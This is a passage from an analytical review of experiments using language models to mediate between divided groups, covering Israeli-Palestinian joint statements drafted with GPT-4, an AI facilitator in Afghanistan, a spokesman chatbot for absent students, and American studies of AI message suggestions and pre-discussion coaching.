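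Organised groups can also behave strategically. Suppose the two supporters of A in the voting-age example dishonestly rank B last in the real vote. B then loses to C by 4 to 1, and under the Schulze method A and C tie for first place. A's supporters have given up a certain win for B, their second choice, for a chance that A wins and a risk that C, the result they like least, wins instead. Strangers have little reason to try this when the statement has no practical effect. A disciplined political movement might, and it could also coordinate the opinions its members submit. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes sincere input, and call for tests in which people try to manipulate it.

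If 70% of participants come from one community and 30% from another, counting individuals lets a statement win every pairwise contest with no support from the smaller one. The revised statements give minorities extra weight, which reduces this problem but does not guarantee the smaller community anything. Projects for divided societies can instead use bridging-based ranking, which ranks statements by their support among groups that usually disagree.

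Tessler and colleagues thought their findings would probably generalise to other groups, and saw no reason to think they depended on anything specific to the UK. They may well be right about other countries where participants are similarly calm. In their 2026 paper, they are more cautious about hostility, and leave open whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real, or whether trust in the system could survive political attack. They also note that in a negotiation between parties or states, everyone would have to agree to use AI before starting. In the British experiments, anyone who disliked the idea could decline to sign up.

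## Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders: joint statements drafted with a language model

In mid-2024, during the war in Gaza, a group of Israelis and Palestinians used a language model to draft joint demands to world leaders. They came from peacebuilding organisations in the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network with more than 160 members. Unlike the British volunteers, they belonged to communities at war, and some, especially the Palestinians, took a political and social risk by joining a cross-border project.

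*Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the process worked. Andrew Konya works for Remesh, the American company whose online platform hosted the dialogues. His co-authors include Wasim Almasri, who works for ALLMEP, and Michiel Bakker, who had helped to develop the Habermas Machine. Konya and his colleagues believe this may be the first study of language models bridging a divide during a high-stakes conflict. They call it a case study because they aimed to help the peacebuilders, not to run an experiment.

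The United Nations has used Remesh for peacebuilding since 2020, holding more than 60 "digital dialogues" in countries including Yemen, Iraq, Lebanon, Haiti and Bolivia. In Libya, the UN diplomat Stephanie Williams used them to support ceasefire negotiations. A digital dialogue is like a very large focus group where people type answers to open questions and vote on each other's answers. The 2024 project also used a language model to turn the answers into statements that all sides could publish.

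### Three separate dialogues, then a joint one

The organisers began with separate dialogues for Israeli Jews (at least 70 active participants), Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza (at least 28) and Palestinian citizens of Israel (at least 13). Palestinian citizens of Israel had their own dialogue because they may not fully identify with either Israelis or Palestinians. Participants discussed their values, their hopes for the future and their "red lines", meaning words or acts that could make further dialogue impossible. The organisers then shared each group's internal points of agreement with peacebuilders on all sides.

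The group that went first had to state its positions before hearing from the others. The organisers had the Israeli Jews go first because theirs was the more powerful side. The plan drew on an older idea in conflict research, in which one side makes a small conciliatory move and invites the other to return it. An ALLMEP leader said afterwards that the separate phase gave people "room to define our priorities before entering joint dialogue".

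The joint dialogue took place in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English. Konya and colleagues estimate that 138 people took an active part. (In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Konya and colleagues put the number at about 120.) Participation fell as the process went on:

| Stage of the joint dialogue | Israeli Jews | Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza | Palestinian citizens of Israel | Total |
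|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the online discussion | 140 | 29 | 21 | 190 |
| Wrote an answer to the same question | 109 | 17 | 12 | 138 |
| Took part up to the last question | 92 | 13 | 10 | 115 |
| Voted on all ten published statements | 50 | 14 | 7 | 71 |

The approval figures come from the final vote, so they describe about 70 people and not 138.

### From typed answers to joint statements

Each of the four dialogues followed the same procedure:

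1. Participants answered open questions in their own words and voted on a sample of other people's answers. A statistical method predicted how they would have voted on the rest.
2. The organisers used the real and predicted votes to select "bridging statements", the answers most likely to appeal to every group.
3. One of OpenAI's GPT-4 models listed the distinct ideas in the bridging statements. It then wrote a short version of each idea, with instructions to stay close to the participants' wording or tone.
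4. Native speakers compared these drafts with the original answers, and a group with members from all sides approved the final wording.
5. Participants voted on every finished statement. This step involved no AI, and anyone with the votes could repeat the count.

The first step usually began with a video call, after which participants followed a link to the platform. The organisers kept the platform open for a few more days for people who had missed the live session.

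GPT-4 had less freedom here than the language model in the Habermas Machine, because it worked from answers that already seemed to have support across the groups. This made it harder for the model to add its own ideas, but it also meant that participants were unlikely to vote on a compromise that none of them had written. Konya and colleagues would like to try a version in which a model proposes new combinations of ideas and participants criticise them, as in the Habermas Machine, with a human vote at the end.

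Predicted votes affected which ideas people could vote on, much as the simulated election did in the British experiments. If the program wrongly predicted that an answer would be unpopular with one group, that answer might never have reached GPT-4. Although participants could reject a bad statement in the final vote, they had no way to restore one that was missing.

### How to find a bridging statement

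Bridging-based ranking rewards support from groups that usually disagree. The Australian policy forum YourView used a version of it in 2012, and the discussion platform Polis and the social network X later developed their own. The organisers of the peacebuilding dialogues combined two methods.

#### Max-min agreement

The simpler method scores a statement by its rate of agreement in the group that likes it least. If *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*, the statement's max-min agreement is

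*a*ₘᵢₙ(*s*) = min { *a*(*s*, *G*₁), *a*(*s*, *G*₂), *a*(*s*, *G*₃) }

The "min" is the level of support in the group least favourable to a statement, and the "max" means choosing statements that make this minimum as high as possible.

Suppose the 71 people in the final vote had to choose between two invented statements, X and Y:

| Group | Voters | Agree with X | Agree with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli Jews | 50 | 48 (96%) | 35 (70%) |
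| Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza | 14 | 4 (29%) | 11 (79%) |
| Palestinian citizens of Israel | 7 | 2 (29%) | 5 (71%) |
| Everyone | 71 | 54 (76%) | 51 (72%) |
| Max-min agreement | | 29% | 70% |

X wins a simple count by 54 to 51, even though most people in both Palestinian groups reject it. Y wins easily on max-min agreement. Israeli Jews made up 70% of the voters, enough to win any simple count on their own. The organisers chose not to make the groups equal because they thought it would be wrong to turn away people who wanted to take part.

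#### The Community Notes model

When selecting bridging statements, the organisers also looked at agreement within smaller groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and religiosity. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that a wrong prediction about one of them will sink a good statement. To reduce this risk, they added a second method from Community Notes, the feature that X uses to decide which user-written notes to show beneath posts. It estimates each vote as follows:

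*v*(*s*, *p*) ≈ *μ* + *i*ₚ + *i*ₛ + *f*ₚ × *f*ₛ

- *v*(*s*, *p*) is person *p*'s vote on statement *s*, with 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement.
- *μ* is the general tendency of all voters to agree with statements.
- *i*ₚ is higher for a person who tends to agree with most things and lower for one who rarely agrees.
- *f*ₚ and *f*ₛ are the positions of the person and the statement on the main line of disagreement. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
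- *i*ₛ is the statement's remaining appeal, after allowing for agreeable voters and for people who like it because it suits their side.

The program looks for the values that best reproduce the actual votes, with a penalty for extreme values. It infers the line of disagreement from who votes alike, without data on which voters are Israeli or Palestinian.

Two hypothetical voters are at opposite ends of the line, with *f*ₚ equal to 1 and −1. For both, *μ* is 0.1 and *i*ₚ is 0. A partisan statement with *i*ₛ = 0.1 and *f*ₛ = 0.8 gets predicted votes of 1.0 and −0.6. A bridging statement with *i*ₛ = 0.6 and *f*ₛ = 0.1 gets 0.8 and 0.6. The first voter prefers the partisan statement, but only the bridging statement appeals to both.

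The organisers wanted statements with a high *i*ₛ and an *f*ₛ close to zero. They measured each statement's distance from an ideal point where *f*ₛ is 0 and *i*ₛ is 2:

*d* = √( *f*ₛ² + (*i*ₛ − 2)² )

The distance is about 2.06 for the partisan statement and 1.40 for the bridging one. They kept every statement whose distance was below a chosen threshold and every statement that scored well enough on max-min agreement.

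One weakness of the second method is that the largest disagreement in the data might not be the one a mediator cares about. About four fifths of the active participants in the joint dialogue were Israeli Jews, so the program could have treated a dispute among them as the main divide. The max-min figures in the final vote avoided this problem because they used the three groups directly.

### Equal power in the final vote

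Participants rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements. The organisers counted the rankings in two ways that gave each group the same influence, whatever its size.

The first was the Dowdall score, which gives a statement one point for each first place, half a point for a second place, a third of a point for a third place and so on. The organisers calculated the average score within each group, and then took the average of the three results:

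*D*(*s*) = [*D*(*s*, *G*₁) + *D*(*s*, *G*₂) + *D*(*s*, *G*₃)] / 3

The second was an instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the remaining statement with the fewest first-place rankings. The organisers again averaged the groups' percentages instead of adding up individual votes.

With 50 Israeli Jews and seven Palestinian citizens of Israel, each of the seven had about as much influence on the rankings as seven Israeli Jews. Two of the three groups were Palestinian, so Palestinians together had two thirds of the weight, whereas a division into Israelis and Palestinians would have given them half. Either division is defensible, but someone had to choose one before the counting could begin. Max-min agreement avoids this problem because it doesn't average the groups, but each additional group can lower a statement's score.

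### Other safeguards against suspicion

Konya and colleagues assumed from the start that the AI would make mistakes, so they used it only where checking its work would be faster or cheaper than having people do the whole task. Participants might also have suspected the organisers or the other side of manipulating the process, and several safeguards addressed this concern.

The team had used GPT-4 for this task in English, but did not know whether it would represent opinions in Hebrew and Arabic faithfully. They generated sets of statements using different mixtures of English and translated instructions. Native speakers, who did not know how each set had been produced, chose the one that best reflected the content, culture and language of the original answers. They always preferred the statements generated from instructions in their own language, so the team used those instructions for the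 separate dialogues. For the joint dialogue, the team ran similar tests and used English instructions that asked for every statement in all three languages. Native speakers then corrected the statements.

During the joint dialogue, participants read each other's answers through Google Translate. Experts had compared sample translations beforehand to choose the most accurate tool, but nobody could check each translation as it appeared. The organisers told participants about this and asked them to write simply. One participant still doubted whether the translation had conveyed their views clearly.

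A fair vote is of limited value if one side wrote the questions, so representatives of each side reviewed the wording of all messages and questions before participants saw them, the draft statements before the final vote, and the results afterwards. This partly answers Palomo Hernández's objection that the developers of the Habermas Machine had set the agenda. The technical team that processed the data was mostly in the United States and Britain, and the organisers made sure it included both Israelis and Palestinians.

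Anonymity protected participants who could get into trouble for cross-border work. It also hid which side an answer had come from, which probably reduced reactive devaluation. One participant felt able to "share openly, without fear of being judged", but another wanted people to "see each other's faces". Anonymity also prevented the organisers from following individuals between stages, so nobody knows how many of the final voters had taken part in the discussion.

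With all of these measures, participants relied somewhat less on the software and more on people. The facilitators chose the expert reviewers, who were ALLMEP staff and two academics with peacebuilding experience, so a participant who distrusted ALLMEP would have had little reason to feel reassured. But ALLMEP had contacts on every side before the project began and would still be working with them afterwards. In this respect the project resembles the insider-partial mediation that Wehr and Lederach described in Nicaragua, with a language model as one of the team's tools.

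### What the participants agreed on

The process produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to residents of the region. These are the approval rates in the group that liked each statement least:

| Audience | Statement, in brief | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|
| World leaders | Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| World leaders | Recognise both sides' trauma | 93% |
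| World leaders | International fund to prepare for a comprehensive solution | 93% |
| World leaders | Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| World leaders | Global coalition for Gaza's reconstruction | 90% |
| Residents | Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Residents | Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 92% |
| Residents | Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 84% |
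| Residents | Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Residents | Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

Each demand had at least 90% agreement in every group, and each message at least 84%. In the March 2025 version, Konya and colleagues reported the 84% for the message about occupation. The smallest group had only seven voters, so one dissenter would have reduced its approval to 86%. All seven must therefore have agreed with nine of the ten statements.

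The ceasefire and hostage release was clearly the top priority among the demands, with a Dowdall score of 0.88 against 0.33 for the next highest. Konya and colleagues write that it was "universally ranked first", but the score implies that some individuals ranked it lower, since unanimous first places would give 1. None of the messages to residents was such a clear favourite.

ALLMEP combined the demands into a joint letter for its work with governments. One demand has since come closer to being met, as ALLMEP (2026) reported the launch of an international peace fund in June 2026. The network lobbies governments in many other ways, so the launch is not evidence that the AI-assisted dialogue influenced anyone.

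#### Red lines

In the separate dialogues, Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza said what they would not accept from the other side and what they would refuse to do themselves. For each of the top three demands that each side made of the other, Konya and colleagues found an at least arguably related limit that the other side had set for itself.

Some of these pairs matched closely. Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews independently said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. Other pairs matched more loosely. Palestinians objected to people who supported the war on Gaza and saw the Israeli army as moral, while the related Israeli red line was harming Palestinian civilians. An Israeli could sincerely oppose harming civilians and still think the army was moral, so the two sides might have disagreed as soon as they discussed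 a particular bombing. Konya and colleagues warn against treating the pairs as equivalent.

The Israeli Jews' list also ruled out "the justification for the attack on October 7". When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed the list, there was strong concern that this would also prevent anyone from discussing why the attack had happened. They agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, while explaining it meant giving a neutral account of its causes, and that only justification would cross the red line. Participants could then introduce a difficult point by saying that they were explaining something, not justifying it.

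People worked out this distinction by talking to each other. GPT-4 had helped word the red line, but they noticed that the wording would forbid too much. This is a good reason for both sides to discuss a model's output before they vote on it, because a vote alone might have approved or rejected the red line without revealing the ambiguity.

### How far the agreement goes

#### The participants were already peacebuilders

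All the participants had volunteered through a network that promotes cooperation between Israelis and Palestinians, so they were far from typical of their societies. Tel Aviv University (2024) published a joint opinion poll that September, in which 63% of Palestinians and 65% of Israeli Jews opposed a detailed two-state agreement. The agreement covered difficult specifics such as the division of Jerusalem, so the poll doesn't show that the public would have rejected the peacebuilders' more general statements. But it suggests that 90% approval among peacebuilders is a poor guide to what a wider public would accept. Surveys by Gallup (2025) also found limited support for a two-state solution in Israel, the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

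ALLMEP has since extended the project. According to ALLMEP's project page, *AI Pulse*, about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders took part in a dialogue and poll in June 2025, before a UN summit on the two-state solution. ALLMEP has also surveyed representative samples of the Israeli and Palestinian public, but it describes cross-border dialogue between ordinary Israelis and Palestinians as a longer-term aspiration. One obstacle was the lack of a suitable online panel in the West Bank and Gaza. The Paris Peace Forum's *AI Pulse for Peace* (2025) describes plans by ALLMEP and Remesh to build the first one.

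#### There was no comparison group

The project had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the technology contributed. The same people might have agreed on similar demands in an ordinary meeting, or with a human editor drafting the demands after the three separate dialogues. Konya and colleagues reply that finding common ground seemed unlikely at the time, and that many people doubted a constructive joint dialogue was possible. An ALLMEP leader told them that without the process "our conversations would be smaller and fragmented". This testimony is useful, but ALLMEP helped to run the project.

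The clearest benefit was speed. The organisers estimated that condensing many opinions into a short list, which can take months when several parties have to negotiate the wording, took a few hours with GPT-4. This made it practical to hold four rounds of dialogue in about four months. However, some participants found the live sessions too fast, and one complained that it was "hard to think".

Konya and colleagues also compare the approval rates with those of citizens' assemblies, whose recommendations generally get between 60% and 95% support. The comparison probably makes the peacebuilders' process look better than it should, since assemblies try to recruit a cross-section of the public and this process recruited people who wanted peace. The researchers more modestly call their work an "existence proof" that such technology can maintain trust and bridge divides in an active conflict. That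 still slightly overstates the evidence on trust, which they did not measure before and after. The evidence for trust is comments from participants and ALLMEP leaders, and the fact that enough people kept taking part.

#### The published results are selective

The organisers published only the agreed statements meant for an outside audience and the earlier findings that had helped the joint dialogue. They withheld each group's approval figures because opponents of peacebuilding might have used them to stir up division. This is understandable in a war, but it means outsiders cannot check how often the process failed to find agreement.

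Small groups can also make it possible to tell which group a percentage describes. An approval rate of 84% is impossible in a group of seven or fourteen people, so it must describe the Israeli Jews, where it would mean 42 out of 50.

ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024) describes the disagreements in more detail. Israeli Jews tended to emphasise building relationships and addressing trauma, while Palestinians emphasised justice, self-determination and ending the occupation. Participants also disagreed about strategy, with 53% wanting to focus on using public pressure to influence leaders and 42% on building public support for peace first. ALLMEP argues that the approaches are compatible and plans to combine them.

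#### General statements are easier to approve

Konya and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding agreement tends to favour bland statements. Few peacebuilders would oppose human dignity, and a call to "recognize both sides' trauma" leaves open what a government should do. The researchers would like future versions to measure how concrete a statement is as well as how many people support it. The developers of HABERMOLT ran into the same problem.

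The messages to residents called for an end to the occupation and for self-determination for both peoples, which are contentious demands in Israeli politics. But none of the five demands to world leaders mentioned occupation or Palestinian statehood, although world leaders arguably have more power over both than residents do. The published results do not show whether such a demand failed to win enough support, was left out when the organisers chose bridging statements, or was never raised in answer to that question.

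### Did it matter that the model was American?

OpenAI built the language model, Google supplied the live translation and Remesh ran the platform. All three are American companies, and the United States was Israel's closest ally. Konya had also developed an earlier version of the method under an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI. Participants could have seen these ties as reasons to doubt the technology's neutrality.

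The case provides very little evidence about whether participants cared that the model's developer was American. The organisers did not compare models from different countries. The invitation described Remesh as a private company and mentioned an "AI-based tool", but did not name OpenAI. Participants could attend optional calls about the use of language models, where Konya and colleagues report that most questions were about vote prediction and how well the models handled Hebrew and Arabic. They do not mention questions about the developer's nationality, and anyone who strongly objected to American AI could have declined the invitation.

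Most prospective participants responded positively to the use of AI. Some thought a language model would be more impartial than a person, while others remained sceptical. One ALLMEP leader initially doubted "whether AI could reflect our political realities". This was a doubt about the model's competence, which the leader could test by reading the drafts.

The human checks also made the developer's identity less important. If GPT-4 had favoured one side's wording, the native speakers and joint reviewers could have corrected it, and the participants could have voted it down. The participants accepted short texts that their own representatives had already examined, so their approval is weaker evidence of trust in an American model than if a chatbot had mediated alone. The result is still encouraging for people designing mediation processes, because the two sides could use OpenAI's model without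 first agreeing about the company.

The checks did not completely remove the developer's influence. Voters could not see which ideas the model had dropped, so they had to rely on the reviewers to notice. Voting also could not protect the confidentiality of political opinions that passed through American companies' servers.

### What practitioners want from such tools

Other people who work on conflicts expect the developer's identity to become a bigger problem. Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025) draws on meetings with mediators, officials, academics and technology companies, including OpenAI and Google's Jigsaw unit. It observes that most language models come from the United States and have learned mainly from English and Western sources, so their suggestions may not make sense to the parties in a conflict. It predicts disputes over "which AI?" to use, in which each party prefers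 a different model and doubts the results from the other's. If rival powers develop separate systems, parties might look for whichever one favours them.

The report suggests putting the same question to several models with different training data and letting the parties examine the answers together. This would at least reveal some of the models' assumptions, and the parties might learn about each other while discussing them. The report also recommends that both sides help design any shared tool and have full access to the data behind it. In the 2024 process, Israelis and Palestinians reviewed the questions and results, but they could not inspect GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

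Another concern is that a powerful party may be able to prepare for the talks with more advanced AI than its opponent has, even if the mediator's own tool treats both sides equally. Mathen and Sharma (2025), in *Re-Programming Peace*, warn that powerful actors could use AI tools to advance their own interests, and call for ethical oversight and international rules. Participants in the Swedish Dialogue Institute's *Mutual Mentorship Program* (2025), which brings together people from Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, asked for more Arabic-language and region-specific models.

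Dialogue Action is also wary of speed, the main advantage that Konya and colleagues claim for their process. The parties may not be ready to accept a quick agreement, or may be unable to persuade their own supporters to accept it. Like some critics of the Habermas Machine, Dialogue Action worries that software that collects opinions efficiently may leave out the conversation through which opponents build a relationship.

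## AI in live conversations between groups: Afghanistan, Japan and the United States

Critics of the Habermas Machine objected that its users never talk to each other and so have little chance to build trust. The classic account of how talking might help is the contact hypothesis, published by the psychologist Gordon Allport in 1954. It holds that members of hostile groups become less prejudiced if they meet under four conditions: equal status, a common goal, cooperation in reaching it, and the support of authorities, law or custom. *From Contact to Enact* notes that later researchers lengthened this list. However, a large 2006 review by Pettigrew and Tropp found that contact tends to reduce prejudice even without Allport's conditions, though it works better with them.

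Contact can also make hostility worse. Good encounters seem to be more common than bad ones, but bad ones are more strongly associated with prejudice. This is especially worrying where groups live apart and have a history of violence. In Afghanistan, a 2019 study by Condra and Linardi suggested that unsupervised contact could increase anxiety and stereotyping. Dartmouth's *Reducing Prejudice in War Zones Proves Challenging* (2024) reported that even prolonged contact there did not reduce prejudice toward migrants.

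The obvious remedy is a facilitator whom both sides trust. *Unveiling the Power of AI*, a paper on Afghanistan, explains that trustworthy intermediaries from both sides were extremely difficult to find, so the researchers decided to try AI instead.

### An AI facilitator in Afghanistan

*E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment held in May and June 2022, less than a year after the Taliban, who are mostly Pashtun, had retaken power. The researchers recruited 64 Pashtuns, 32 Tajiks and 32 Hazaras and put them in online groups of four. Each group was single-sex and had two Pashtuns and two members of the other ethnic groups. To meet Allport's condition of equal status, the researchers chose only graduates aged 23 to 37. Participants also had to know English, so they were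 far from typical Afghans.

Each group had two tasks that required cooperation. Its members first spent two hours writing a proposal about Afghanistan's frozen assets, then three days drafting a policy for improving informal settlements. They could see each other's ethnicity but not names.

In 24 of the 32 groups, a conversational agent joined the discussion. It was much simpler than today's chatbots:

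1. A small neural network labelled each comment as an issue, an idea, or an argument for or against an idea.
2. The program linked the comments in a tree, so that an idea hung from the issue it addressed.
3. It chose a comment and posted a question about it, at a rate of about one message for every three from participants.

In one example from the study, somebody suggests cultural exchange programmes and the agent posts "What are the merits of this idea?" The agent expressed no opinions. It also had no way to recognise a prejudiced remark, so in principle it could have posted the same question about a bigoted proposal. The other eight groups used the same website without the agent.

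Sahab and colleagues measured prejudice by asking participants for the closest relationship they would accept with a member of the other group, from marriage (1) to exclusion from the country (7). They measured anxiety about meeting the other group on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average score | Before | After two hours | After the three-day task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice, with agent | 3.04 | 2.94 | 2.78 |
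| Prejudice, without agent | 2.50 | 2.84 | 3.00 |
| Anxiety, with agent | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Anxiety, without agent | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.20 |

On both measures, the change over time differed significantly between the two conditions. But about two thirds of the difference in prejudice comes from the groups without the agent. Their average rose by 0.50, while the average with the agent fell by 0.26. That rise would fit the theory that unsupervised contact does harm, but it is based on just eight groups and was not statistically significant by itself.

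By chance, the groups without the agent started out less prejudiced, so some of the change may be that difference evening out. Anxiety started near the bottom of the scale, and the two conditions ended with almost the same scores. The statistical tests also treated the 128 participants as independent, although members of a group read the same messages, which probably made the results look more certain than they were.

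The effect on participation is easier to believe. In the three-day discussion, people with the agent contributed an average of 26 ideas and 1,909 words, compared with 20 ideas and 1,504 words without it. The researchers tried three versions of the agent, including one that focused on raising issues and one that asked for ideas, and found no evidence that their effects on prejudice or anxiety differed. Perhaps any polite question, asked regularly, would have worked as well. A human facilitator might have done as well or better, but the experiment did not include one.

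#### What the participants knew

The researchers told participants that the agent was an AI. They phoned them beforehand to explain its role, named it "AI facilitator" on the website, and gave it a profile picture with the letters "AI". They also told participants about the research team, which included Afghans, and the institution behind it. Sahab and colleagues suspect that the link to a research institution helped, because it may have given the agent some of the official backing that Allport thought contact between groups needed. They call for further research to check this.

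They describe the agent as neutral because it represented none of Afghanistan's ethnic groups, but they report no measure of whether participants thought it was fair. People might become less prejudiced in a discussion even if they find its facilitator irritating or biased. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that the agent was useful, but very little about whether participants saw it as legitimate. It also does not show whether the makers' identity mattered, since everyone with the agent was told the same thing about them. Another experiment, which labelled facilitators as AI or human, comes closer to showing how people react to a machine in this role.

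### A spokesman for people who are absent

The Afghan discussions required both sides to take part and to share a language. In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both requirements with a chatbot that represents an absent group. They built it on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Three Chinese students at Japanese universities met online and wrote a plan, in Chinese, for preventing conflicts in an imaginary international dormitory. The researchers gave the chatbot the meeting transcript, the plan and the students' self-introductions. Nine Japanese students, in groups of three, then worked on their own plan and spent half an hour discussing it with the chatbot in Japanese. Eight others spent the same time reading the Chinese students' material in translation.

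None of the eight measures showed a statistically significant difference between the chatbot users and those who read the document, although the paper's abstract reports that the chatbot reduced anxiety and improved understanding of the other side more than reading did. Hata and colleagues reasonably point out that 17 people are too few to detect a moderate benefit. Still, the averages are less impressive than the abstract suggests. On a seven-point scale, average anxiety fell from 5.30 to 4.13 among chatbot users and from 4.40 to 4.06 among readers, so the chatbot users started out more anxious and ended at about the same level.

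Seven of the eight measures improved across the two conditions combined. Every participant saw the Chinese students' views in some form, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of those views from the effect of taking part.

In interviews, eight of the nine chatbot users said they felt safer than they would have with real Chinese students, partly because a clumsy remark could not hurt a machine. Seven said they were now less reluctant to meet Chinese students but no keener to seek them out, whereas four of the eight readers wanted more contact. Readers were also more likely to imagine the Chinese students as individuals. Three chatbot users said they had left it to the chatbot to think about the Chinese side, although the exercise was meant to get them to do so themselves.

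#### Did the Chinese students authorise it?

The three students had consented to the study and supplied the material. They took no part in the sessions with the Japanese students, and Hata and colleagues do not report that the three approved any of the chatbot's replies in advance. Two of them checked all 30 replies afterwards. The first judged that 21 repeated something the group had explicitly said, eight fitted the reviewer's own views, and one did neither. The second put the numbers at 17, 11 and two, respectively.

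The chatbot failed in three replies. In one, it mixed up two students' life stories. In another, it introduced a cultural conflict that nobody had mentioned. In the third, it overstated a point that the reviewer disagreed with.

This is a good score for accuracy, but it does not show whether the absent group authorised what the chatbot said. When the Japanese students made a new proposal, the chatbot had to react on behalf of people who had never seen it. A diplomat in that position would ask for instructions. The researchers told the chatbot to label its inferences as inferences, which helps the listeners, but the absent group still cannot veto the chatbot's statements. Some Japanese students also found the chatbot too accommodating, and one doubted whether real Chinese students would be so agreeable.

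Even if the three students had approved every word, they would not have had the authority to speak for other Chinese students in Japan, who had not chosen them as representatives. This hardly matters when the dormitory under discussion is imaginary, but between communities in conflict, an unauthorised concession could destroy trust in the whole process. In the Israeli and Palestinian project, people from each side approved the wording of joint statements before the final vote. A spokesman chatbot could work the same way, with the absent group approving each reply before the other side saw it, but the conversation would no longer be live.

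### Suggested wording and private coaching in the United States

American researchers have mostly tested AI in less conspicuous roles, where it helps people speak for themselves. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) studied online conversations between people who disagreed about gun control. A language model suggested rewordings that restated the other person's point, acknowledged it as valid or were more polite. According to a summary in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026), the suggestions improved partners' ratings of the conversation and their "democratic reciprocity", roughly a willingness to respect opposing views. The suggestions did not systematically change anyone's position on policy.

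#### Who stays in the conversation

Huq and colleagues let people choose whom they talked to, because a pleasant conversation is of limited use if opponents avoid each other afterwards. In 80 online sessions, 711 Americans discussed topics such as immigration in small chat groups. After each of four three-minute rounds, they could move to another group. Some participants received messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could send, edit or ignore, while others received no help.

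The researchers gave GPT-4o one of two instructions. In the "individual" version, it received only the user's opinion and had to reinforce it, "even if it is divisive". In the "relational" version, it also received the other group members' opinions and had to acknowledge their points and look for common ground, while staying true to the user's view.

To measure segregation, the researchers calculated the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a group:

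*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)(*x*ⱼ − *m*) / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)²

Here *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the opinions of two people in the same group, *m* is the average opinion, and the sums run over every such pair, counted once in each direction. Suppose four people rate a policy at 7, 6, 2 and 1. Then *r* is about 0.92 if 7 is paired with 6 and 2 with 1, and −1 if 7 is paired with 1 and 6 with 2.

With relational suggestions, *r* fell by an average of 0.135 over the session, a significant improvement on the groups without AI. Individual suggestions had no significant effect on *r*, but with them the average difference of opinion *between* chat groups grew faster than without AI. Whoever writes the instructions for such a tool can therefore influence whether opponents keep talking.

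Few participants changed their opinions. Those with AI help were no more likely to switch groups than those without it, but when they did switch, they ended up among different people than unassisted switchers did. Huq and colleagues think friendlier messages made mixed groups easier to stay in. In a supplementary experiment in May 2026, they showed people the relational advice as a plain written instruction and found no detectable effect on segregation, so people apparently needed the actual sentences rather than just the advice.

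GPT-4o wrote 37% of the messages in the relational condition. Across both versions, people sent 96% of the suggestions they adopted unchanged. Earlier research suggests that people think less of a message if they believe AI helped to write it, so the warmth might not last if people learned that GPT-4o had written some of the messages.

#### Thinking before talking

A private AI coach does not intervene in the group's conversation. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, reported an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The groups discussed work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

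Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot built on Google's open model Gemma 4. Its instructions were to help people state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason, without trying to change their minds. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video. Each group then had a ten-minute text chat without AI.

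The researchers scored every relevant message for qualities such as the reasons it gave, its respect for counterarguments and its attempts to find agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video, with an effect size *d* of 0.31:

*d* = (average with chatbot − average with video) / standard deviation

About 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. Writing alone produced no detectable improvement. The chatbot's benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed (*d* = 0.38), with no sign of it in groups without opponents. This is encouraging for mediation, which is meant for people who disagree.

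One reason for caution is that Gemma 4 also did the scoring. Its total scores correlated fairly well (0.70) with those of human raters on a sample of 108 messages. But on respect for groups, which a mediator between hostile communities would most want to measure, the correlation was only 0.05, partly because most messages got the same score.

The coaching had a smaller and less lasting effect on feelings. Straight after it, chatbot users said they understood their opponents' reasons better than people in the other two conditions. By the end of the discussion, those differences were no longer significant. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gave people some of the benefits of a discussion in advance, and that the others caught up during the real one.

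The chatbot showed little sign of steering anyone. Its users were more likely to change their opinions before the discussion, but the total amount and direction of change were similar in all three conditions. Most users also agreed that it stayed neutral. The feedback survey had no question about whether they cared who built it.

### How far the AI intrudes

The AI in these experiments intrudes to very different degrees. A coach or message editor helps one person, a facilitator addresses everyone, and a spokesman speaks on other people's behalf. An adviser would intrude even more by telling the parties which option to choose. None of the experiments so far included one, but Cheng, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication*, asked 12 students in Taiwan to imagine one.

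| Role | What the AI contributes | What the other side has to accept | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private coach | Questions that one person sees | An opponent who prepared with AI | Li and colleagues: 1,173 people |
| Message editor | Wording that a person can send | Messages partly written by AI | Huq and colleagues: 711 people |
| Facilitator | Questions to the whole group | AI guiding a shared discussion | Sahab and colleagues: 128 people |
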